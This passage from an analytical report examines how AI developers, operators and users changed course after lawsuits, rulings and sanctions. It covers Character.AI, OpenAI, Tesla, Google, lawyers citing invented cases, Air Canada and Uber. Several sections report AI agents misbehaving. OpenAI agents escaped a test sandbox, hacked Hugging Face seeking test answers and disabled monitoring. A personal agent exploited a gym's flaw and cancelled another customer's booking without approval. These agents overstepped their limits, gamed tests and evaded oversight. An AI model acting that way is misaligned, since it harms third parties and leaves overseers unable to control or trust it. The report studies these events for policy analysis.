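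| Drivers, after no-fault laws limited lawsuits | How they drove, and whether they drove at all | Deaths rose in some studies and not in others | From no change to an 18% rise in American studies |
| Employers under workers' compensation | Equipment and working conditions | Fewer deaths than with no employer liability | About a third, by extrapolation |

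## What AI companies changed after they were sued

Bereaved parents, crash victims, publishers and the state of California have sued AI developers, and most of those companies changed something around the same time. Their reasons are harder to establish than those of the Texas drillers, whose regulator had set deadlines months in advance. A lawsuit usually follows a death or a scandal that also attracts reporters, regulators and legislators, any of whom might have forced the same change. No one can observe what the same company would have done after the same accident without the lawsuit. The dates of the changes help a little, as do comparisons with rivals that sold similar products but had not been sued.

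### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to hook children, and that the chatbots had drawn her son into sexualised conversations and failed to help when he wrote about suicide.

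The company started with inexpensive measures. It had already added a pop-up with a suicide helpline. When Garcia sued, it announced a clearer disclaimer that the characters were not real people, a notice after an hour of use, and changes to its models to make minors less likely to see sensitive content. In December 2024, days after families in Texas sued, it announced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers. In March 2025, it began offering parents a weekly summary of their child's activity.

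In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She accepted that the app could count as a product where the claims concerned its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Five months later the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. It offered them interactive stories instead.

That is a real limit on what the system can do, and the company imposed it after trying warnings and retraining, much as DuPont and Snap had tried warnings. But the company faced many pressures besides the ruling. In September, more families sued, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered Character.AI and several other companies to explain how they protected children. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. The day before the company's announcement,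 two senators proposed banning such chatbots for minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators.

The company also gave up a small part of its audience. Its chief executive said that fewer than a tenth of users gave their age as under 18. Adults kept all the features they had, and the company added video generation and a social feed that same year.

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, on terms they did not disclose.

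### What the bankruptcy leaves for claimants

On 12 October 2026, Character.ai filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) gave the lawsuits even more prominence.

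Character.AI's finances suggest that lawsuits were a smaller problem than computing costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration to the court. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, but its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. That left a gap of at least $8.5 million a month before salaries and legal fees, and Garcia did not sue until October 2024. In the first eight months of 2026, the company spent about $7 million a month on computing, and as of August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

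404 Media's Jason Koebler argued that other AI companies have similar costs and survive because they can raise more money or subsidise AI with advertising. Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths may well have put investors off. If so, liability did more damage than the legal bills alone. The company listed potential litigation liabilities among the causes, but it had reason to blame something other than its business model.

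A bankruptcy filing halts private lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims are normally paid after lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy itself, and they share what is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. The company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer won the platform in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. CBS News describes Disney's $20 million as the price of a licence, while Law360 describes it as a baseline bid. Even if Disney's money is added to the winning bid, the total is barely more than the minimum figure given for the debts.

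Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings about how the company would treat the lawsuits. Families with open claims may have a better chance against Google or the founders, since bankruptcy normally halts only lawsuits against the bankrupt company.

A buyer in a bankruptcy sale usually takes the business free of old claims, so the chatbots can keep running under an owner who owes nothing for what they did before. Because liability did not determine what the new owner must restrict, public officials tried to. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that dozens of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy. They were evidently not satisfied that the ban on open-ended chat for minors was enough. Character.AI later announced that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

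This is an example of the judgment-proof problem, but unlike the company in the usual textbook case, this one did respond to liability while it was losing money. It restricted its product almost a year before it filed. The threat of liability can influence a company that later proves unable to pay, as long as its managers still hope to save it.

### OpenAI after the death of Adam Raine

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died that April. They alleged that ChatGPT, then running the GPT-4o model, had given him explicit instructions for suicide, according to 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*.

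OpenAI acknowledged on the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls, which it launched on 29 September. Parents can link their account to their teenager's if the teenager accepts. They can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off voice and image generation, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI added age prediction, which estimates whether a person is under 18 from how they use ChatGPT. Users estimated to be under 18 get stricter limits on content such as sexual role-play. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age.

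OpenAI also retrained the model. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Snap had also said that few people used its speed filter.

Some of this work was under way before the Raines sued. In April 2025, complaints from users led OpenAI to withdraw an update that had made GPT-4o flatter them. In early August it introduced reminders to take a break and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model, though it soon restored GPT-4o for subscribers who missed it. The retraining seems to continue that work. The new restrictions on teenagers are more likely to have resulted from the lawsuit, since OpenAI announced them in the three weeks after it.

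Others were also pressing OpenAI in those weeks. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, wrote that "the recent deaths are unacceptable". Both had a say in OpenAI's plan to restructure, which gave them more leverage than most officials. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covered OpenAI too, and Adam's father testified before the Senate. California's legislature was considering a companion-chatbot bill that called leaving children with poorly protected chatbots "a reckless social experiment" (Kelley Drye, *Too Much Chatter*, 2025). On 23 September, six days before the parental controls were available, Bonta said he was encouraged by OpenAI's response (Bloomberg Law, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025).

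The lawsuit partly created these pressures. Bonta was referring to Adam Raine when he said that one harmed child was too many, and the Raines' complaint had made the conversations public. If the family had stayed silent, the officials would have had a weaker case. The lawsuit may therefore have influenced OpenAI mainly by giving regulators and journalists evidence, and much less by making the company fear a particular sum in damages.

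The conduct of Character.AI's rivals suggests that a company does not have to be sued before it restricts its chatbots. Anthropic has barred users under 18 from its chatbot from the start, which costs it relatively little because it earns most of its money from businesses. Meta had not faced a suit like Garcia's over its AI characters, but it retrained its chatbots in August 2025 to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, after Reuters exposed internal rules that allowed them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters, although it was under legal pressure by then because it was about to go on trial in New Mexico over child safety on its social networks. Garcia's suit against Character.AI did not deter Elon Musk's company xAI, which launched a flirtatious animated companion nine months later, in July 2025.

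OpenAI intended the restrictions on minors to let it relax those on adults. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would become less cautious and would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age, though the company later postponed the erotica. Age prediction makes it possible to limit what minors can do while making the product more permissive for everyone else.

### Tesla after the Miami verdict

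Tesla is the only company here that a jury ordered to pay. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend. Her family sued in 2021. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had won earlier trials over Autopilot and settled other cases, and it sought to overturn this verdict.

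The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot run on roads it was not designed for. American crash investigators had recommended this specific limit years earlier, and General Motors had built such a limit into its Super Cruise system in 2017. Super Cruise works only on roads the company has mapped, and a camera checks that the driver is looking ahead. No verdict had forced General Motors to do this, though it may have had future lawsuits in mind.

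Tesla made its largest safety change before the Benavides verdict. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more driver alerts and temporarily suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. The federal road safety agency had been investigating Autopilot for more than two years by then, so regulation explains this change better than the lawsuit does.

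In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane, as standard on new cars in North America. But it sold drivers a more capable system in its place, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also steers through city streets. A few weeks earlier, California's motor vehicle department had found Tesla's marketing of Autopilot misleading and threatened to stop it selling cars in the state for 30 days unless it changed the wording. Tesla dropped the name from its marketing there within about two months and avoided the suspension.

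In December 2025, four months after a jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla for a crash involving a distracted driver, Musk said that the newest version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text in some traffic conditions. Tesla was also expanding its driverless taxi service in Texas. The verdict was very large for a single crash but small for a company whose value depends on investors' belief in self-driving cars. Chen and Hua's theory predicts less autonomy when the AI causes the harm, and Obidzinski and Oytana's predicts more when the human does. Tesla has always blamed its drivers, so its move toward more autonomy perhaps fits the second theory.

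### Google after the Munich ruling

Google shows AI Overviews, summaries written by an AI model, above many of its search results. In January 2026, people who searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam" saw an AI Overview saying that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The AI had confused the publisher with other companies. The overview's lead source was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

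The publisher and a subsidiary complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process a complaint sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days later a search still produced much the same text. On 28 May the regional court in Munich granted most of the injunction they wanted. The judgment (LG München I, 2026) forbids Google from repeating eight statements about the publisher and seven about the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It does not award damages.

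According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), the Munich court applied a new legal theory to an ordinary falsehood. German courts had previously held search engines liable for other people's web pages only after someone reported an obvious violation. The Munich court instead treated the AI overview as Google's own statement, because the AI had composed it in its own words and made claims that none of the linked pages contained.

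The ruling also weakens one of the easier responses to liability, which is to rely on users to check the answers. Google had argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges answered that readers had no reason to check a self-contained answer that gave no hint it might be unreliable. They added that a general need to verify every overview would defeat the purpose of the feature, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. A more prominent warning on each answer might still help Google in a later case, but by the court's reasoning it would also undermine the feature's purpose.

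Google's disputed answer had already changed before the judgment. Searches now produced a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google said the old text had disappeared because of a machine learning update and argued that no injunction was necessary. The court disagreed, because the algorithms might produce the claims again and Google had not signed a binding promise with a penalty attached. The correction covered one company's name and came after the complaint, and perhaps after the case was filed, but a routine update may have made it by chance.

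Google announced an appeal in June but no restriction on AI Overviews as a whole. A spokesperson told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) suggests that Google could withdraw AI Overviews from Germany if it loses on appeal, but notes that the company was planning to put them at the centre of its new search page.

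The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the effect could be much larger. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he cites tests in which about 10% of overviews contained mistakes, and calculates that Google would produce 16,000 faulty summaries a second at that rate. His figure wrongly assumes that every search produces an overview, and most errors harm nobody. An injunction also covers only the people who go to court. Google could most easily obey this one by blocking certain statements about two publishers, or by showing no overview when someone searches for them. A rule that made Google pay every victim of a false summary would give it a reason to check each answer against its sources, which the Munich judges thought it could do.

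Google has restricted AI Overviews before without a court order. In May 2024, after the feature had advised people to put glue on pizza, it limited overviews for nonsensical questions and reduced its use of jokes and forum posts as sources. In January 2026, after the *Guardian* found misleading health advice, it removed overviews from some searches about liver tests. Public embarrassment led to clearer limits on what the feature could do than the Munich lawsuit had by the summer of 2026, although other legal threats were also growing. Publishers had complained to the European Commission about lost traffic, and the Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac was suing in Ontario because an overview had falsely identified him as a sex offender.

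### OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face

The order of events is clearest in the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI announced its main changes three months before California sued. The agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, and their attack in July lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for answers to the test. They reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

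OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and brought in outside investigators. It immediately stopped its most advanced models from running research tasks in which they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 18 August it announced that it had paused one type of training for two weeks. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold and that staff were reviewing research tasks one at a time before letting them resume. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) described this as slowing the development of new models.

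According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, and experts estimated that computing for the investigation alone had cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. This denial is weak evidence of why OpenAI added the safeguards, because a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to avoid making a fix look like an admission of fault.

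California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also considers the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

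The suit cannot have caused the changes OpenAI made in July and August, but the prospect of a suit may have. Fifteen states were demanding answers in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and OpenAI's lawyers would have expected claims from the first day. OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to the courts. Its agents had compromised its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, and it could not rely on test results if it could not contain its models during the tests.

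The penalties California seeks would not obviously justify such spending. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a fraction of what the investigation cost. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of consumers or misleading statements, which could produce a far larger sum. A court order or the loss of profits could cost more still. OpenAI had to decide in August without knowing any of this.

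Two days after the suit, OpenAI published an account of its safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. Much of the document described what OpenAI had done since July, and a company probably could not design and install such monitoring in two days.

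Anthropic is the most useful comparison with OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests. California's November suit named only OpenAI. Comparing what each company changed in the following months would help separate the effect of the lawsuit from the effect of discovering the breaches. Anthropic had limited its strongest hacking model to selected organisations in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face incident, which shows that a developer may restrict access to a dangerous ability before anyone sues over it.

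OpenAI mostly restricted where its models could act and under what supervision, and it did not give up on building more capable ones. In August, according to Axios, many research tasks involving its Astra model were still on hold because of the model's hacking abilities. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was the company's strongest public model.

The lawsuit may also affect what OpenAI tells the public. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect company lawyers to push for less candour about risks, because a published warning helps to prove that harm was foreseeable. Bonta used OpenAI's publications against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. But he also accused the company of misleading the public, noting that it had disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably conclude that withholding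 information also carries legal risk.

### Sorting the changes

| Company | Change | Kind | Timing | Other main pressures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Clearer disclaimer and notice after an hour | Warning added | With the Garcia suit, October 2024 | Press |
| Character.AI | Separate model for teenagers | Behaviour retrained | After the Texas suit, December 2024 | Press |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for minors | Access restricted | After the Garcia ruling, November 2025 | Regulators and new laws |
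| OpenAI | Break reminders | Warning added | Before the Raine suit, August 2025 | Press and users |
| OpenAI | Parental controls and age prediction | Access restricted | After the Raine suit, September 2025 to January 2026 | Attorneys general and the Senate |
| OpenAI | Better responses to distress | Behaviour retrained | Before and after the Raine suit | Users |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o withdrawn from ChatGPT | Capability removed | After the Raine suit, February 2026 | Little remaining use |
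| Tesla | More alerts and temporary lockouts | Warning added and access restricted | Before the Miami verdict, December 2023 | Federal safety agency |
| Tesla | Autosteer no longer standard | Capability removed from basic cars | After the verdict, January 2026 | California regulator and subscription sales |
| Google | Corrected text about one publisher | Behaviour changed, by whatever means | After the complaint, before the ruling | None known |
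| Google | Appeal, with AI Overviews still in place | No change | After the ruling, June 2026 | European regulators |
| OpenAI | Research tasks paused, internet access limited | Access restricted | Before California's suit, July and August 2026 | States and its own security |

OpenAI and Tesla each removed a capability, and neither lost much by doing so. Hardly anyone still used GPT-4o, and Tesla's customers could pay for a more powerful system than Autosteer. The limits on access mostly affected teenagers, who bring in little revenue, or models that were still in the laboratory. No company took a major function away from paying adults without offering a replacement. This is consistent with what Snap and the implant suppliers did.

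Liability may also lead companies to drop planned features on their lawyers' advice. Such decisions are mostly missing from the record because companies rarely announce them and there is no victim to sue. They could matter more than any of the changes in the table. Finding them would require internal documents, or a comparison of what the same companies launch in places with stricter and looser liability rules. If the Munich ruling survives the appeal, researchers may be able to make that comparison using Germany.

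## What happened when operators and users of AI were held responsible

Courts have punished users of AI far more often than developers, and most of those users had filed court papers. Language models used for legal research sometimes invent judgments, with plausible names, dates and judges. When a lawyer copies an invented judgment into a brief, liability has an unusually good chance of working, because the lawyer's signature identifies who is responsible and the penalty usually falls on the lawyer personally. Checking whether a case exists also takes only a minute or two in a legal database.

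### Lawyers who cited invented cases

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit in New York against an airline. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers cited nine cases that ChatGPT had made up, and stood by them after the court asked for copies. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) examines how federal judges handled similar cases under Rule 11, which requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before they file. Fines ranged from $250 to $7,500. Judges sometimes also made lawyers pay the other side's costs, which came to $85,568 for a lawyer who had misused AI in four related cases.

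Some penalties in 2026 were harsher. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court that ordered an attorney to pay more than $55,000 and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the attorney incompetent to practise. In June a federal judge in Mississippi discovered that both sides in a dispute had cited invented cases. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that she removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from her district for two years.

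Most penalties are much smaller. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the most complete public database of these cases. Of its 50 entries dated from 22 April to 6 May 2026, 18 involve lawyers in private practice. Nine of those 18 record a sum to pay, and the median is $2,500. Another 28 entries involve people who represented themselves. None of them had to pay anything, and most received a warning.

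*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases and found that lawyers who promptly admitted an error once it was spotted were much less likely to face serious consequences than those who misled the court or blamed others. But serious errors nearly always had serious consequences, so lawyers could not safely skip checking for errors and rely on admitting them later.

### Why the number of cases keeps rising

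Charlotin's database held about 712 decisions from around the world in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By October 2026 it held 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026 (Demir, *Commit or Abstain*, 2026). A separate British tracker, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 that month (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

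Many observers conclude that sanctions are failing. Rodriguez calls them ineffective and quotes an Indiana judge who wrote that earlier penalties had "evidently failed to act as a deterrent". The lawyer before that judge had filed invented citations on three occasions. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations*, argue that the rise in such cases contradicts predictions that well-publicised sanctions would make people more careful.

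But the number of briefs caught citing invented cases can rise while lawyers become more careful. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs with AI's help in one year, 5% cite an invented case, and courts notice a tenth of those, or 50 briefs. The next year lawyers file 100,000 such briefs, only 2% cite an invented case, and courts notice a fifth of those, or 400 briefs. Courts have caught eight times as many, although the share of briefs citing an invented case has fallen by more than half.

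Lawyers' use of AI has grown. In a 2025 survey cited by Rodriguez, 54% of lawyers at private American firms said they used generative AI at work. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the share among summer associates, the law students who work at firms between terms, rose from 80% to 96% in a year. No one knows how many court filings AI helped to write, so no one can calculate what share of them contain fabrications.

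Courts have also become better at catching fabricated citations. Judges now know what to look for, and some expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. The ABA Journal reports that a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not done so. Charlotin's collection has also become more thorough. By October 2026 it included 939 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than it had near the end of 2025.

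The figures for lawyers alone are a little more encouraging. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), published by a legal technology company, counts 14 American decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 by about 10 October 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 465, more than double the 2025 total, whereas the 2025 total was almost fifteen times that of 2024. Sanctions may have helped slow the growth, but such a fast rise could not have lasted long anyway.

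A better test would compare courts with different rules. In federal courts in New York and two neighbouring states, a judge considering Rule 11 sanctions without a request from the other side must find that the lawyer acted in bad faith. One judge there declined to punish a lawyer for citing three invented cases because the lawyer had been, at most, extremely careless. Most other federal courts require only unreasonable conduct. Researchers could check a random sample of briefs from both kinds of court and compare how many contain invented material. That would measure what lawyers do, including the mistakes that judges miss.

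### Whether the fine is worth avoiding

Economic theory predicts that lawyers will respond to the chance of paying as well as to the amount, and the chance may have fallen. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, gives these American totals from Charlotin's database:

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 524 | 668 |
| Cases involving lawyers | 208 | 256 |
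| Cases involving people without a lawyer | 308 | 405 |
| Cases with a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Referrals to a disciplinary body | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

The share of cases that led to a monetary sanction fell by half, even though Langham describes an ongoing crackdown. The share of cases involving self-represented people barely changed, so it cannot explain the fall. Unfinished cases explain some of it, because in six of the 50 entries from the spring the court had so far only ordered the filer to explain what had happened. The 2026 share will therefore end up higher than 9%, but it would have to double to match 2025.

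Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and needs half an hour to check whether the 15 cases in a brief exist, so the check costs $150. If the fine is $2,500, the check saves money on average when skipping it carries more than a 6% chance of a fine.

Whether the chance of a fine is high enough to make checking worthwhile depends on how often the AI invents cases. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early models invented or garbled about 25% of their citations, compared with 1.23% for the best version from mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. If errors are independent of each other, a brief with 15 citations from GPT-5.1 has a 64% chance of containing a bad one, and courts would need to impose fines for only about one in eleven briefs with bad citations to make checking worthwhile. With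 the mid-2024 model, the chance of a bad citation falls to 17%, and courts would need to impose fines for more than one in three.

A fixed fine therefore gives lawyers less reason to check as the AI improves, much as the expert in De Chiara and colleagues' model stopped checking once the system was reliable enough. Most lawyers probably care more about other possible consequences than about the fine, such as paying the other side's fees, explaining themselves to a client, or being named in the newspapers.

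A lawyer also needs to check whether a real case supports the argument, which takes longer. According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database involved a genuine authority cited for something it did not support. Reading 15 judgments properly could take five hours, which costs $1,500 at $300 an hour. A $2,500 fine would justify that expense only if skipping the reading carried at least a 60% chance of a fine.

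### A check, not a limit

Lawyers have kept using AI despite sanctions, as the survey of summer associates shows, and courts have mostly not asked them to stop. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice* (2025) reports more than 100 orders by American judges on the use of AI. A few ban AI-generated filings, and others require lawyers to disclose that they used AI. Newer rules focus on checking the content of filings. Florida's, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty, and Texas may require anyone who signs a filing to state that its citations and quotations are not fabricated.

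These rules add little to lawyers' existing duties to the court, but they replace a vague standard with a specific instruction. Evidence from medicine suggests that this could help, because doctors changed their practice more when the law specified what they had to do than when it changed the damages.

Rodriguez wants Rule 11 to be stricter. A lawyer whose opponent asks for sanctions has 21 days to withdraw the filing without penalty, so lawyers risk little by filing first and checking later. He would end this grace period for filings that cite invented authorities, apply the test of reasonable conduct everywhere, and let judges award costs to the other side without waiting for a request.

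The companies that sell AI to lawyers have faced much less pressure. A California lawyer told the court he had relied on Lexis+ AI, a product from one of the two main legal database companies. The judge held that good faith use of a reputable tool was no excuse, fined him, and made him notify the state bar. LexisNexis had protected itself by warning users to review any citation without a link. In a study published in 2025, legal research products that draw on real case databases gave false answers to between 17% and 33% of questions.

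Hay and Spier theorize that liable customers will pay more for a safer product, and there are signs of this. Charlotin sells an automated citation checker, and the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers free ones. But checking software also makes errors. Liu and colleagues planted mistakes in excerpts from briefs and tested how well several AI systems found them. One built on GPT-5 found 84% of the mistakes, but most of its alarms were false. Another, built on Claude Opus 4.8, raised fewer false alarms but found 63%.

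Part of the problem is access to the law. Many American judgments are missing from free databases, so a checker that cannot find a real case may flag it as fake. Canada has a single free database of court decisions, and a tribunal there could reasonably expect a litigant without a lawyer to search it. An American without a lawyer may have no affordable way to check. Liu and colleagues fear that heavier sanctions would lead such people to stop using AI, even though they have the most to gain from it. The sanctions would then limit AI use among people with few alternatives, while lawyers with database subscriptions carried on using it.

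### Air Canada's chatbot

A business that puts a chatbot on its website has more control over it than a person who asks it a question. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about flights to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The chatbot also linked to a page on the airline's website, which said the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused him a refund, offered him a $200 coupon and promised to correct the chatbot.

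Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told him, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

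When reporters checked Air Canada's website after the ruling, the chatbot was gone. If the ruling was the reason, this is one of the few cases in which an operator responded to liability by withdrawing an AI system. But Air Canada did not explain the removal, and C$812 is a trivial amount for an airline. By then the story had appeared around the world, which probably worried the company more than the award did. The company might also have expected claims from other passengers, since a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to thousands of people, and each of them could now cite the ruling as a precedent.

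### The person closest to the machine

Air Canada chose to use the chatbot, decided what it was for, and could remove it. Other people held responsible for an automated system have far less control. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency, had been looking down.

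The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle, and never predicted her path correctly. Uber had set the car's original emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's own software was driving. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

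In 2019 prosecutors said they saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The next year a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a human takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish developed the idea from accidents including the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The plane's autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, leaving the pilots in a situation they had little practice handling because of automation, and much of the public blame then went to them.

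Vasquez fits the description only partly. She could have kept her eyes on the road, and the investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. Prosecuting her may teach other test drivers to put their phones away. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never requires them to step in, and only Uber could address that, by putting a second person in the car, using a camera to check that the driver was watching, or leaving the emergency braking system on.

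Uber did make changes of this kind. It stopped testing after the crash and resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018 with lower speeds, two people in each car and the original emergency braking switched on. Vasquez's prosecution cannot have caused these changes, because she was indicted almost two years later. Before it resumed testing, Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family, lost its permission to test in Arizona, and come under federal investigation. Uber could respond to these pressures by changing the system, whereas Vasquez could respond to prosecution only by changing her own behaviour.

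Lawyers who cite cases invented by AI can decide whether to use it, have time to check its work, and can delete anything they do not trust. They are therefore not in a "moral crumple zone", where a person is blamed for the behavior of an automated system they had little control over.

### The fitness class

The Australian whose agent interfered with a gym's waiting list had less control than a lawyer, though more than Vasquez. The Australian Computer Society's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* calls him Andrew and says he was using OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model act as a personal assistant. He asked it to book his morning workouts, and it found a way to reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) explains that the agent found the gym's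 system let customers cancel each other's bookings. It then cancelled the booking of the person at the top of the list.

Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), stressed that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a person review the agents' actions. It told organisations that run online services to test their software for flaws and check who is making each request.

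That advice divides the work sensibly, but booking an exercise class already looks like a low-risk task. To see the risk, Andrew would have had to guess that the gym's software was faulty and that his agent would exploit it. But he had a warning by the time he asked about the waiting list, because the agent had already got around the limit on advance bookings. A court could reasonably treat the second request as more careless than the first.

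### What an operator or user can restrict

Each of the limits that an operator can place on an agent leaves a gap:

| Limit | How it works | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent gets its own account, which can open only certain files or can read but not change them | Harm done with the access it needs for the job |
| Tools | The agent can use only approved programs and websites | Misuse of an approved website that has a flaw |
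| Spending | The bank or the software refuses payments above a set amount | Losses that involve no payment, such as deleted records |
| Approval | A person must confirm certain actions beforehand | Harm that the request for approval does not reveal |
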